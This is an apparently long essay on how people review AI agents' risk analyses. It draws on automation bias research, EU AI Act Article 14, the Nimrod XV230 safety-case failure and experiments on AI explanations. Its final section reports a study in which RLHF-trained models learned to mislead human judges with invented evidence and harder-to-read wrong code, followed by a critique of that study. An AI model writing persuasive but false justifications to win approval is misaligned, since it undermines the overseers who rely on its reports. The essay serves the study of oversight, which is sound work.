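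Inattention also doesn't explain some errors. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) define weak automation bias as following an aid without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to reach, and strong automation bias as following it despite knowing of that evidence. In the disk-space example, a user shows the weak form by never opening the folder, and the strong form by opening it, seeing the recordings and deciding that the agent must know what they are. Making the folder easier to inspect would help only with the weak form. An experimenter can't distinguish the two from button presses alone.

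### What later reviews support

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025 with 19,774 participants. They treat complacency and automation bias as one phenomenon. Drawing on earlier reviews, they identify trust and cognitive load as the most important factors, and note that a more accurate aid can increase automation bias by increasing trust. Their conclusions about workload and reliability agree with Parasuraman and Manzey's.

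They differ from the attention account only on competing tasks, which they say are not necessary for automation bias because it also occurs when people have a single task. In the research they summarise, the difficulty of verifying that the automation is working correctly matters more. They also find in their own review that people who put more effort into verification are less complacent about wrong AI recommendations, and that explanations often fail to reduce the bias.

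The evidence on expertise is mixed. Romeo and Conti report that experience may reduce overreliance without eliminating it, whereas Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that nine of its studies showed automation bias and four did not. Five of those nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own work.

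That is somewhat reassuring for reviewers who know their own files, but the pilots who shut down the engine were also experts at a familiar task. The review by Romeo and Conti may overstate automation bias, since it included only published studies focused on automation bias or overreliance, and researchers may publish such studies more readily when they find the effect.

The effect of time pressure is also less settled than the attention account might suggest. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes conflicting findings on whether time pressure increases automation bias and suggests that the answer depends on the task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The evidence that the bias exists is therefore stronger than the evidence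 for any particular rate. The 41% and 65% figures come from one task with one aid, so there is no reason to expect the same rates from people reviewing an agent.

### From the cockpit to the approval prompt

The omission result is the most relevant to agents' risk analyses. Like the simulator's monitor, an agent that writes a risk analysis before each action usually reports problems, so a reviewer may come to take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. The commission result is more relevant to the agent's proposal than to its risk analysis, because the reviewer receives the proposal with or without the analysis.

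The simulator's aid displayed a short instruction without reasons. An agent also gives reasons for its proposal, and both may rest on the same mistake. The reasons could make a wrong proposal more convincing, but they could also help the user catch the mistake, since the user can check a claim such as "This folder holds temporary files". The flight experiments can't show which effect is larger.

The participants could check the aid much more easily than an agent's reviewer can check a risk assessment. Their evidence was always accurate, was on the same screen as the aid's message and took a second to read, and the experimenters had told them to trust the evidence. The owner of the audio folder would have to open another window, look through the folder and recognise the recordings, with nothing on the approval prompt to indicate that they should look there. If people place more undue trust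 in an aid when it is harder to verify, as the research summarised by Romeo and Conti indicates, the reviewer is more likely than the participants to skip the check.

Other differences favour the reviewer. An agent waits for an answer, so the reviewer doesn't have to decide within ten seconds while steering with a joystick, and can ask the agent to list the files first. But the participants flew the simulator themselves and could see every gauge throughout, while a reviewer may have been doing something else during the steps that led to the request, and attention can fall further over a long session.

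The aid in the simulator also failed on 12 of 100 events, and participants were warned that it would. An agent doing routine work may fail much less often. If the attention explanation is right, its reviewer should then catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

*Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure that researchers could adapt to risk text. It counts the cases in which a person changes a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the system's output. Reviewers could see only the command and decide whether to approve it, then read the agent's risk analysis and decide again. Each change from refusing a harmful action to approving it would count as false reassurance. But deciding first makes people think about the command, so the method would miss the effect on reviewers who would otherwise read only the analysis.

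### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses the term "automation bias" in Article 14, on human oversight. The article applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. It would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but would not cover one that tidies a private laptop.

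Article 14 requires the companies that provide such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must enable the people responsible for oversight to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also enable these people to remain aware that they may tend to rely on the output automatically or too much, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances.

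Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of products already covered by EU safety law.

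In the simulator studies, teaching students about automation errors cut the share of wrong instructions they followed from 64% to 43%, so a provider that explains automation bias to overseers may do some good. The same teaching did not reduce omission errors, and the pilots who shut down an engine already knew that they should look for other signs of fire. Romeo and Conti cite legal scholars who argue that the AI Act does not adequately address automation bias in joint decisions by people and AI systems. Article 14 sets no limit on how often overseers may accept a wrong output, and it does not require anyone to measure how often they do.

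## The Nimrod safety case: a risk assessment that missed the fatal hazard

The participants in the simulator experiments followed a computer's short messages while steering with a joystick. Engineers and officials had years to examine a fire hazard on the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230, but they accepted a written assessment that had never properly dealt with it, and 14 people later died.

### What a safety case is

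A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020). The Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management* explains that the oil, nuclear and rail industries developed it after inquiries into their failures showed that following rules and tracking past results were not enough to ensure safety.

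Britain's nuclear inspectors work from the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), which says a safety case should show a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. For an aircraft, the claim might be that leaking fuel cannot catch fire in a certain compartment. The argument might be that nothing there gets hot enough to ignite it, and the evidence would be temperature measurements. A critic can challenge any of these steps. If one pipe in the compartment reaches 400 degrees, the argument fails, and the engineers have to change the aircraft or find a better argument. An agent that writes only "The risk of this action is low" makes a claim without giving any argument or evidence to check.

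Engineers usually support the argument with a hazard log, a numbered list of things that could go wrong. They estimate each hazard's severity and likelihood and combine the two into a risk class. A hazard stays open until somebody shows that it is under control.

### The fire on XV230

On 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in mid-air, XV230 caught fire and exploded over Helmand province in Afghanistan. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry into the wider causes, and the government published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

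The fire started in a compartment beside a fuel tank. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers, a duct ran through the bottom of this compartment, close to fuel pipes, carrying hot air between engines so that the crew could restart them in flight. The manufacturers had fitted the duct in about 1969, added a branch in about 1979 and installed permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. In the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on the duct. The crew could not reach the compartment, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

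Investigators had to cut short their work at the crash site because enemy forces were nearby, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes the manufacturer, BAE Systems, as saying that nobody would ever finally determine the cause. The doubt is mainly about where the fuel came from. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited it, and two outside agencies confirmed the main findings of the RAF's own board of inquiry. A good safety case would have had to address fuel reaching that duct from any source.

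### Who wrote it, who checked it and who accepted it

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun in April 2001. The work lasted until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the *London Review of Books* article *Normalisation of Deviance*.

BAE Systems carried out the first two phases for the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, a Ministry of Defence group that managed support for the fleet. The team carried out the third phase itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, took no part, and very few of them knew the document existed.

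When BAE Systems handed over its work, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". A hazard could have both labels, and the fire hazard from the duct (H73 in the log) did. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave the impression at the 2004 handover meetings that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left in this state. The project team did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

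The project team then classified the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader, George Baber, told the inquest they had graded an explosion in that compartment "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. Under such schemes, even a catastrophic hazard can be acceptable if it is judged unlikely enough, so one wrong estimate was enough to end work on H73. The team had reason to doubt the estimate, because the added branch of the duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004.

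On paper, this arrangement gave the Nimrod three sets of checks. If each of three checkers misses one hazard in five and they work independently, all three will miss a given hazard 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the second and third accept the first one's work without reading it, the rate stays at 20%, and their signatures add no safety.

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Those involved therefore treated the safety case as a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise, aiming to complete the document rather than find hazards.

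Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If every flight has the same risk *p* of a fire, the chance of 10,000 flights without one is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is still about 5% when *p* is 3 in 10,000. Such a record therefore cannot confidently rule out a risk that high, which would mean about a 26% chance of a fire in the next 1,000 flights. The Nimrod's risk was also not constant, since the RAF had added permanent refuelling equipment and had used the ageing aircraft much more heavily from the late 1990s. By the same arithmetic, a user who has approved 100 of an agent's deletions without losing anything cannot confidently rule out a loss in about 3 of every 100.

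In the 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave described faults he had found in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote very long documents, sometimes to justify their invoices or to give the report a "thud factor". They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether authors had followed the process, but not whether their argument was right. Most seriously, authors set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. He saw the same danger in Goal Structuring Notation, which presents a safety argument as a diagram with the main claim at the top. If that claim is that the system is safe, the author may build everything below it to fit.

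The assumption of safety was only one cause. The Ministry of Defence was trying to cut the costs of its logistics organisation by 20% in five years while the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased the demands on the Nimrod. In the review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave wrote that these pressures distracted the project team from the safety case. A review team had warned in 1998 that such pressures threatened safety, but officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". An overloaded team might have signed almost any safety case, so the accident cannot show how much the document itself contributed to the failure to check.

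People already believed the Nimrod was safe before anyone wrote a safety case, and had flown it with the dangerous duct for decades. The review's evidence is strongest for Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He also believed that bad safety cases were worse than useless because they gave people a false sense of security. This is plausible, since without a finished file it would have been obvious that the new requirement to examine the aircraft had not been met. But nobody can observe what the project team would have done without the file, and inquiries of this kind begin with accidents, so they provide little evidence about safety cases that prevented one.

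### Shorter documents that start from the risk

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. The armed services and their regulator would write them instead of industry, with major input from front-line maintainers and operators. Each type of aircraft would have one document, kept up to date throughout the aircraft's life and backed by a single register of risks. The document would be short, proportionate, accessible and easy to understand. The old official definition required a "compelling, comprehensive and valid case" for safety. His replacement asked for reasonable confirmation that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that nobody could reduce them further without disproportionate effort.

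John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, proposed that because no system is absolutely safe, whoever writes a safety case should argue that the risks are under control and say where further work is needed. Haddon-Cave endorsed their proposal.

Haddon-Cave told the Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference in 2013 that the government had accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations. That does not show that the new format works, and part of the advice would do little to improve agents' risk assessments. The invented analysis of the audio folder was three sentences long and easy to understand, so it met several of the six criteria, but it was still wrong. It left out what someone who used the folder would have known and what the agent had not checked. A better version would be just as short: "I have not opened this folder. I am assuming from its name that it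 holds only temporary files."

### The defence of written safety cases

Safety engineers who defend these documents accept much of the criticism. A year before the review, Kelly had published an article on seven traps in writing safety cases, including treating the document as the goal and having too few people skilled at challenging safety cases rather than writing them. In British nuclear regulation, the operator has to produce the case, and inspectors then assess it. The international standards that the Office for Nuclear Regulation follows also require independent verification. The office's guide includes an appendix on the faults that Haddon-Cave identified.

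On this view, the Nimrod accident shows what happens when nobody challenges a safety case, and is no reason to abandon the method. Haddon-Cave agreed, calling safety cases "invaluable" when properly used. The view fits the facts, since the independent adviser had not read the reports. But people could use it to excuse any failure, because after an accident they can always find a challenge that somebody should have made. Researchers would need to compare projects with and without safety cases to settle the question.

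Habli and colleagues looked for evidence of this kind and judged it weak. This admission deserves some weight because they are York safety engineers, and their own field depends on safety cases. Their main source, a 2017 review published by NASA, relied on existing literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work. Reports on large projects that had used safety cases were little more than detailed anecdotes. Some critics argue that the money would be better spent on detailed rules for each type of equipment. Habli and colleagues reject the objection that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they take seriously the risk of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

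Habli and colleagues do not conclude that safety cases fail. The effect of safety cases is hard to measure because serious accidents are rare, companies seldom share their documents, and no company will pay to develop the same system twice so that researchers can compare methods. Habli and colleagues therefore propose studying how a safety case might change what engineers do. In one outline, researchers would compare a structured safety case for aircraft software with a hazard log and with the standard certification records. They would measure how well engineers understood the ways the software could contribute to accidents, then count safety incidents over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might add very little for familiar wheel-braking software but reduce incidents with software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground.

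They also suggest that safety cases may work by pushing engineers to understand their own system better, a benefit that automation could remove. If so, much of the value comes from writing the safety case. When an agent writes the risk analysis, the reviewer hasn't done that thinking and can gain the understanding only by reading the text.

### From the safety case to the approval prompt

QinetiQ's sign-off shows that people can take reassurance from a document they have not read. The finished report reassured QinetiQ because it was a sign that somebody had done the work. An agent's risk text could similarly reassure a user who only glances at it. Changing the wording would not help this user much, but a line in a fixed place listing the files the agent had opened might.

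BAE Systems and its predecessors had designed the Nimrod, so the company was assessing its own work, as an agent does when it assesses the risks of its own actions. But BAE Systems also concealed how much of the assessment it had left undone, unlike an agent that has simply made a mistake.

The Nimrod's checkers had months to read the reports and could have sent them back, whereas a person reviewing an agent's action may give the approval prompt a few seconds. That makes the failure to read easier to understand, and it means a document long enough to set out claims, arguments and evidence would be useless. The reviewer also sees many short analyses instead of one long one. Some of the agent's mistakes will be discovered within days, which gives the reviewer a chance to learn how far to trust the text. The Nimrod project team had no such chance, because the hazard could remain for decades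 without causing a fire.

The people who knew the Nimrod best, and who would die if the safety assessment was wrong, had no part in approving the assessment. When a private user reviews an agent's action on their own laptop, they know the files and bear any loss, so Haddon-Cave's recommendation to involve the operators is already met, provided that the user looks at the files. An employee who approves an agent's changes to another department's records is in much the same position as the Nimrod project team, because other people know the records better and would bear the loss.

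## Written explanations attached to wrong answers

A user who reads an agent's risk analysis at least has reasons to examine. QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading it, and the aid in the flight simulator gave instructions without reasons. To study whether explanations help people catch mistakes, researchers have asked people to answer questions with advice from an AI system that is sometimes wrong. Some participants see only the advice, and others also see an explanation of it. If explanations help, the participants who see them should follow wrong advice less often without rejecting more of the right advice.

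### More agreement with right and wrong advice

For some years the evidence seemed to favour explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out a weakness in that evidence. It examined eight earlier tasks in which people had done better with an AI system that explained itself, and in every one the AI would have done better without the person. In one task, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and about 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone managed 87%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it will raise their score, whether or not they understand its reasons.

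Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks and analysed data from about 100 people for each version of a task. In two tasks, participants judged whether a beer or book review was mostly positive. In the third, they answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

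Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the screen highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer. For the logic questions, participants read one or two sentences of argument. This makes the logic task the closest of the three to an agent's risk analysis. One of the researchers based the arguments for the correct answers on a test-preparation book and wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone. When the AI chose a wrong answer, these participants therefore read a plausible argument for it.

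On the beer reviews, participants who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. When they also saw highlighted words, they were right 88% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations made no clear difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. But on the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

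For the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by about 5%. Most people working alone had correctly judged the reviews that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious errors and learned to rely on it less. Participants received the correct answer after every question, which a person approving an agent's actions rarely does.

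Participants also valued the explanations more than their results justified. On the logic questions, 63% of one group that saw explanations said the AI had helped them, compared with 45% of the group that saw only its answer and confidence, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Users saying they like an agent's risk analyses is therefore weak evidence that the analyses protect them.

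### What written reasons did to each kind of error

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, ran a similar experiment with reasons written by a language model. The 95 participants, 47 trained tutors and the rest online workers, judged whether a tutor's praise of a student followed the guidelines for effective praise, such as crediting effort rather than talent. GPT-4 gave a verdict and a short justification. Each participant made 20 judgements on each of several versions of the screen, and the AI's verdict was wrong on four of every 20.

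The items the AI got wrong were also hard for people, and participants misjudged 53% of them without AI help, averaged over the two groups. They misjudged 71% when they saw the AI's verdict and 77% when they also saw its reasons. On the items the AI got right, their error rate fell from 24% without help to 17% with the verdict and 14% with the reasons as well. The written reasons had a statistically significant effect on both kinds of item, while highlighting phrases in the tutor's response had no clear effect on either.

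Overall accuracy was 72% with the verdict alone and 74% with the reasons, a difference that chance could explain. Participants paid some attention to the reasons, since their average time per item rose from six or seven seconds to between ten and twelve. Even with the extra time, they were more likely to adopt the wrong verdicts when reasons came with them.

The tutors were more sceptical than the online workers. When shown only the verdict, they followed wrong advice 66% of the time, against 76% for the online workers. With written reasons, the tutors' rate rose to 75% and the gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The gap was significant again when the screen showed both reasons and highlighted phrases. The tutors' scepticism also led them to reject more of the right advice.

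Whether the written reasons help overall depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In 1,000 judgements at the experiment's error rate, the AI would be wrong on 200. The written reasons would lead people to follow about 13 more of its wrong verdicts and to reject about 28 fewer of its right ones. They would therefore do more harm than good if following wrong advice were more than about twice as bad as rejecting right advice. For the delete command, following wrong advice is much more than twice as bad.

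But agents are probably wrong less often than one time in five. If 20 of 1,000 proposed actions were harmful and the same rates applied, the written explanations would lead people to approve about 1.3 more harmful actions and refuse about 34 fewer harmless ones. The explanations would do net harm only if approving a harmful action were more than about 26 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That could easily be true of deletions and payments, but not of edits that the user can undo. The rates come from judgements about praise, so the calculation shows only how the balance shifts with the stakes and the agent's reliability.

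### Giving up a correct answer

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion and again afterwards. The researchers could therefore count how often an explanation led someone to abandon a correct answer, the measure proposed for risk text at the end of the flight-simulator discussion.

Participants looked at a table of facts about a university student and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. Each judged 15 students, and the AI's prediction was correct for 11 of them. The analysis covers 283 people in four groups. One group saw no explanation, and each of the other three saw the weight the AI gave to each fact, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

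ChatGPT wrote the texts from the same numerical weights and added possible reasons. In one text, it wrote that unemployment was 8.9 when a student enrolled, which suggested a fairly stable economy and might have helped the student find part-time work. This reasoning was not part of the prediction model, which had only given the unemployment figure some positive weight. An agent's explanation may similarly give a reasonable motive for an action that the agent chose for some other reason.

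When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, the participant switched to the AI's answer in 48% of cases if the AI was right and 34% if it was wrong. The text explanations had their strongest effect on people who said they had no experience with AI, who switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. The text made them more willing to switch but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. People with AI experience who read the same kind of text switched 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

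The two figures for inexperienced people rest on very few participants. Seventy-four people saw the text explanations, and Spillner and colleagues do not report how many of them lacked AI experience. Across all four groups, inexperienced people gave up correct answers 40.2% of the time and experienced people 32.3%. The overall rate was about 34%, which implies that roughly one case in five came from an inexperienced person. If the same held in the text group, about 15 people produced the 73.3% figure. Each saw only four wrong suggestions and had not always been right beforehand, so the figure probably reflects about 40 decisions. Chance could move it by about 14 percentage points in either direction. Spillner and colleagues present the comparison only as a description of their data and did not test it.

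The study's statistical model gives stronger evidence that text persuades people. For people without AI experience, the odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with no explanation, although the data are compatible with anything from 2 to 22 times. For people with AI experience, the model implies a factor of about 1.8.

The researchers also tested whether participants had read the explanations. In the second round of the study, which covered text and bar charts, they hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the option that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the people who reached this test, 87% failed it. All of them had first given the answer that the AI then suggested, and participants generally spent about half as long on a suggestion when it agreed with their own view.

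This matters for accurate risk analyses as well as wrong ones. A user who asked for more disk space and already believes a cache folder is disposable would have little reason to read the agent's text closely. A sentence in the middle about unsaved recordings might go unread, as the hidden instruction did.

### Reading the explanation instead of the evidence

In the disk-space example, the user could trust the agent's text or open the folder. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 online participants a comparable choice. Each judged eight claims from fact-checking websites, aided by a language model's verdict of "true" or "false" and its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two documents containing the underlying evidence with one click on the same screen. They decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

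One group read an explanation that only restated the verdict and the percentage. A second group read reasons for the verdict, and a third read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the two documents. The AI was wrong about half of the claims. The table shows the results beside those from the experiment on judgements of praise, whose two groups are averaged.

| Task and what participants saw | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed | Gap (percentage points) |
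|---|---|---|---|
| Judging praise: verdict only | 71% | 83% | 12 |
| Judging praise: verdict and written reasons | 77% | 86% | 9 |
| Fact-checking: verdict and certainty only | 36% | 73% | 37 |
| Fact-checking: with reasons for the verdict | 39% | 76% | 37 |
| Fact-checking: with reasons for the uncertainty | 32% | 71% | 39 |

Written reasons did little to help people tell right advice from wrong in either task. In the fact-checking task, the differences between the three groups were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a smaller one, so it cannot rule out that written reasons made people follow wrong advice a few percentage points more often.

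The explanations led people to read less of the evidence. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened every document for every claim, compared with 57% of those given reasons for the verdict and 55% of those given reasons for the uncertainty. The term "false reassurance" describes this kind of fall in checking, but here it did not clearly lead to worse decisions. Perhaps the explanations summarised the documents well enough for people to read less without missing much. Several participants also wrote that a mismatch between the explanation and the documents had alerted them to an error.

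The conditions were unusually good for checking. The documents were short enough to read within the five-minute limit, the instructions described them as reasonably reliable, and only three of the 208 participants never opened one. Warren and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which people clicked on a language model's linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time. An approval prompt for a delete command usually neither shows the folder's contents nor links to them, so checking is at least as hard for its reader as it was for the people given links. The AI was also wrong so often that anyone who read a few documents had good reason to keep reading them, whereas a reviewer whose agent is nearly always right gets no such encouragement.

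### Showing a second answer

Explaining one answer may make people agree with it, so Bansal and colleagues tested explaining two. In one version of their experiment, the AI explained its two most likely answers when its confidence was low, and only its first choice otherwise. Confidence was a good guide to the AI's errors, since seven of its eight wrong answers on each set of reviews fell in the less confident half. Participants agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, because someone who doubts the AI still has to work out the right answer.

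Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a similar idea with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. They selected the questions on which the model was least confident from a large set covering general knowledge, science, long documents and deception. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, before giving their own. On the 122 questions used for the final comparison, people were right 38.3% of the time with this help and 28.4% without it. The model alone scored 37.7%.

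People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions that the model had answered correctly. These were only 38% of the questions but accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. On questions that the model had got wrong, where a person was most needed, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which chance could explain. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of overreliance. That is plausible, but accuracy on the model's mistakes did not fall, so the figures do not show that the two answers misled people overall. When the model was wrong, its second answer may also have been wrong, in which case neither explanation could help.

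Examining individual cases, Xu and colleagues found that participants tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. People might respond the same way to an agent that wrote "This is probably a cache folder, but it might hold recordings", because the likelier possibility comes first. The suggestions helped most when they reduced the work of checking, for example by narrowing a long document to one specific possibility. On tedious questions, people used wrong suggestions as a shortcut instead of checking them.

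The same researchers tried another form of help, in which the model split each question into smaller ones and people answered those the model was least sure about. This worked well for some tasks, but it failed on all 17 test questions about whether an AI system was behaving deceptively. The model divided the conversations by topic, so people answered questions about things like gardening advice, but none about whether the AI was deceiving its user. An agent that writes its own risk analysis also chooses which risks to discuss. A reviewer could check every listed risk and still approve a harmful action because the agent had left out the one that mattered.

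### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose, often without noticing, how much effort a decision deserves, which suggests that they are not simply bad at using explanations. They can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer, or accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks an error. People check when the benefit of a right answer outweighs the effort of checking, and an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking considerably easier.

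On this account, many experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much work as answering the original question. Someone judging an answer about a passage of text must read the passage either way, and an AI's written argument adds more reading. To estimate the calories in a photographed meal from the AI's list of ingredients, a person has to judge each ingredient, which is no easier than judging the whole meal. The extra seconds that Chen and colleagues measured fit this pattern.

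Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people, who used a simulated AI to find the way out of mazes. They could vary the difficulty of the mazes, and a route through a maze is hard to find but easy to follow. When the maze was easy, people who saw an explanation followed wrong answers as often as those who saw only the answer. As the mazes became harder, explanations made people follow wrong answers less often. Explanations also helped more when they were easier to understand, and people followed fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid more for correct ones. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations of harder mazes.

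A simple inequality shows what the account implies for approval prompts. Let *p* be the chance, in the reviewer's opinion, that the action is harmful, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the harm, *L* the loss if the action goes ahead, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that the user with the full laptop thinks there is a 2% chance that the cache folder contains valuable files, would recognise them four times out of five, and would need ten hours to replace them. Checking the folder saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 600 minutes, or 9.6 minutes, and takes five, so the user should check. If the agent then writes, without grounds, that the risk is low, and the user lowers the chance to 0.5%, checking saves an average of only 2.4 minutes, and it is rational for the user to skip it.

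Suppose the text also says that the newest files in the folder are 14 sound recordings and gives a link that plays one. The check takes perhaps 15 seconds, is worth making even at 0.5%, and reveals the mistake. A risk analysis can lower both sides of the inequality, because it reassures the reviewer and makes checking easier. It reduces overreliance when the second effect is larger. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied effort and reward but deliberately left trust aside, so their experiments do not measure the reassuring effect.

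The check must also be able to expose a wrong answer. An agent could attach five real cache files as evidence that the folder holds temporary data. The user could inspect them in seconds but would learn nothing about the recordings. A person can test a proposed route through a maze by following it until they reach the exit or hit a wall. Few claims about files, payments or messages are as easy to settle.

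Warnings are easier to check than assurances. If an agent proposes to run a long installation script and warns that line 212 deletes a directory, the reviewer can check that line instead of reading the whole script. If the agent says that nothing in the script deletes anything, the reviewer would have to read all of it to be sure, because no single line can prove that. On this account, specific warnings should help reviewers most when the action is complicated, and reassuring text should seldom justify the time reviewers save by relying on it. Text with no information about the action cannot make checking easier, though it may still affect the reviewer.

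The effect of reward in the maze experiments also suggests that a private user with irreplaceable files would check more than an employee who approves changes to someone else's records. But in the flight experiments, making pilots accountable for their performance did not clearly improve it, so raising the stakes may be a less reliable way to get people to check than making the check easier.

### Text that training has made persuasive

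The explanations in these experiments came from researchers or from models not trained to persuade the participants. Developers could, however, train an agent on people's reactions to its text, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict people's ratings, and training then favours outputs with high predicted ratings. As with human ratings of an agent's safety checks, this can favour persuasive text even when it is false.

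*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could judge a model's outputs on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students of computing or electronics to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

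Training made the models more convincing but hardly more correct. On the story questions, judges approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it, a rise of 24.1 percentage points. With a reward model built from general ratings of chatbots, the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, the rate rose by 18.3 points. The trained models supported wrong answers with evidence that they invented or took selectively from the story. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the simple tests that the judges wrote.

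Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the training code and concluded that the set-up was unrealistic. The code cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to a few hundred tokens each. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward model received no story at all. The model being trained therefore seldom had enough information to find the right answer, and the reward model could not identify it, so training could only reward plausible arguments. In their own runs with the original code, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

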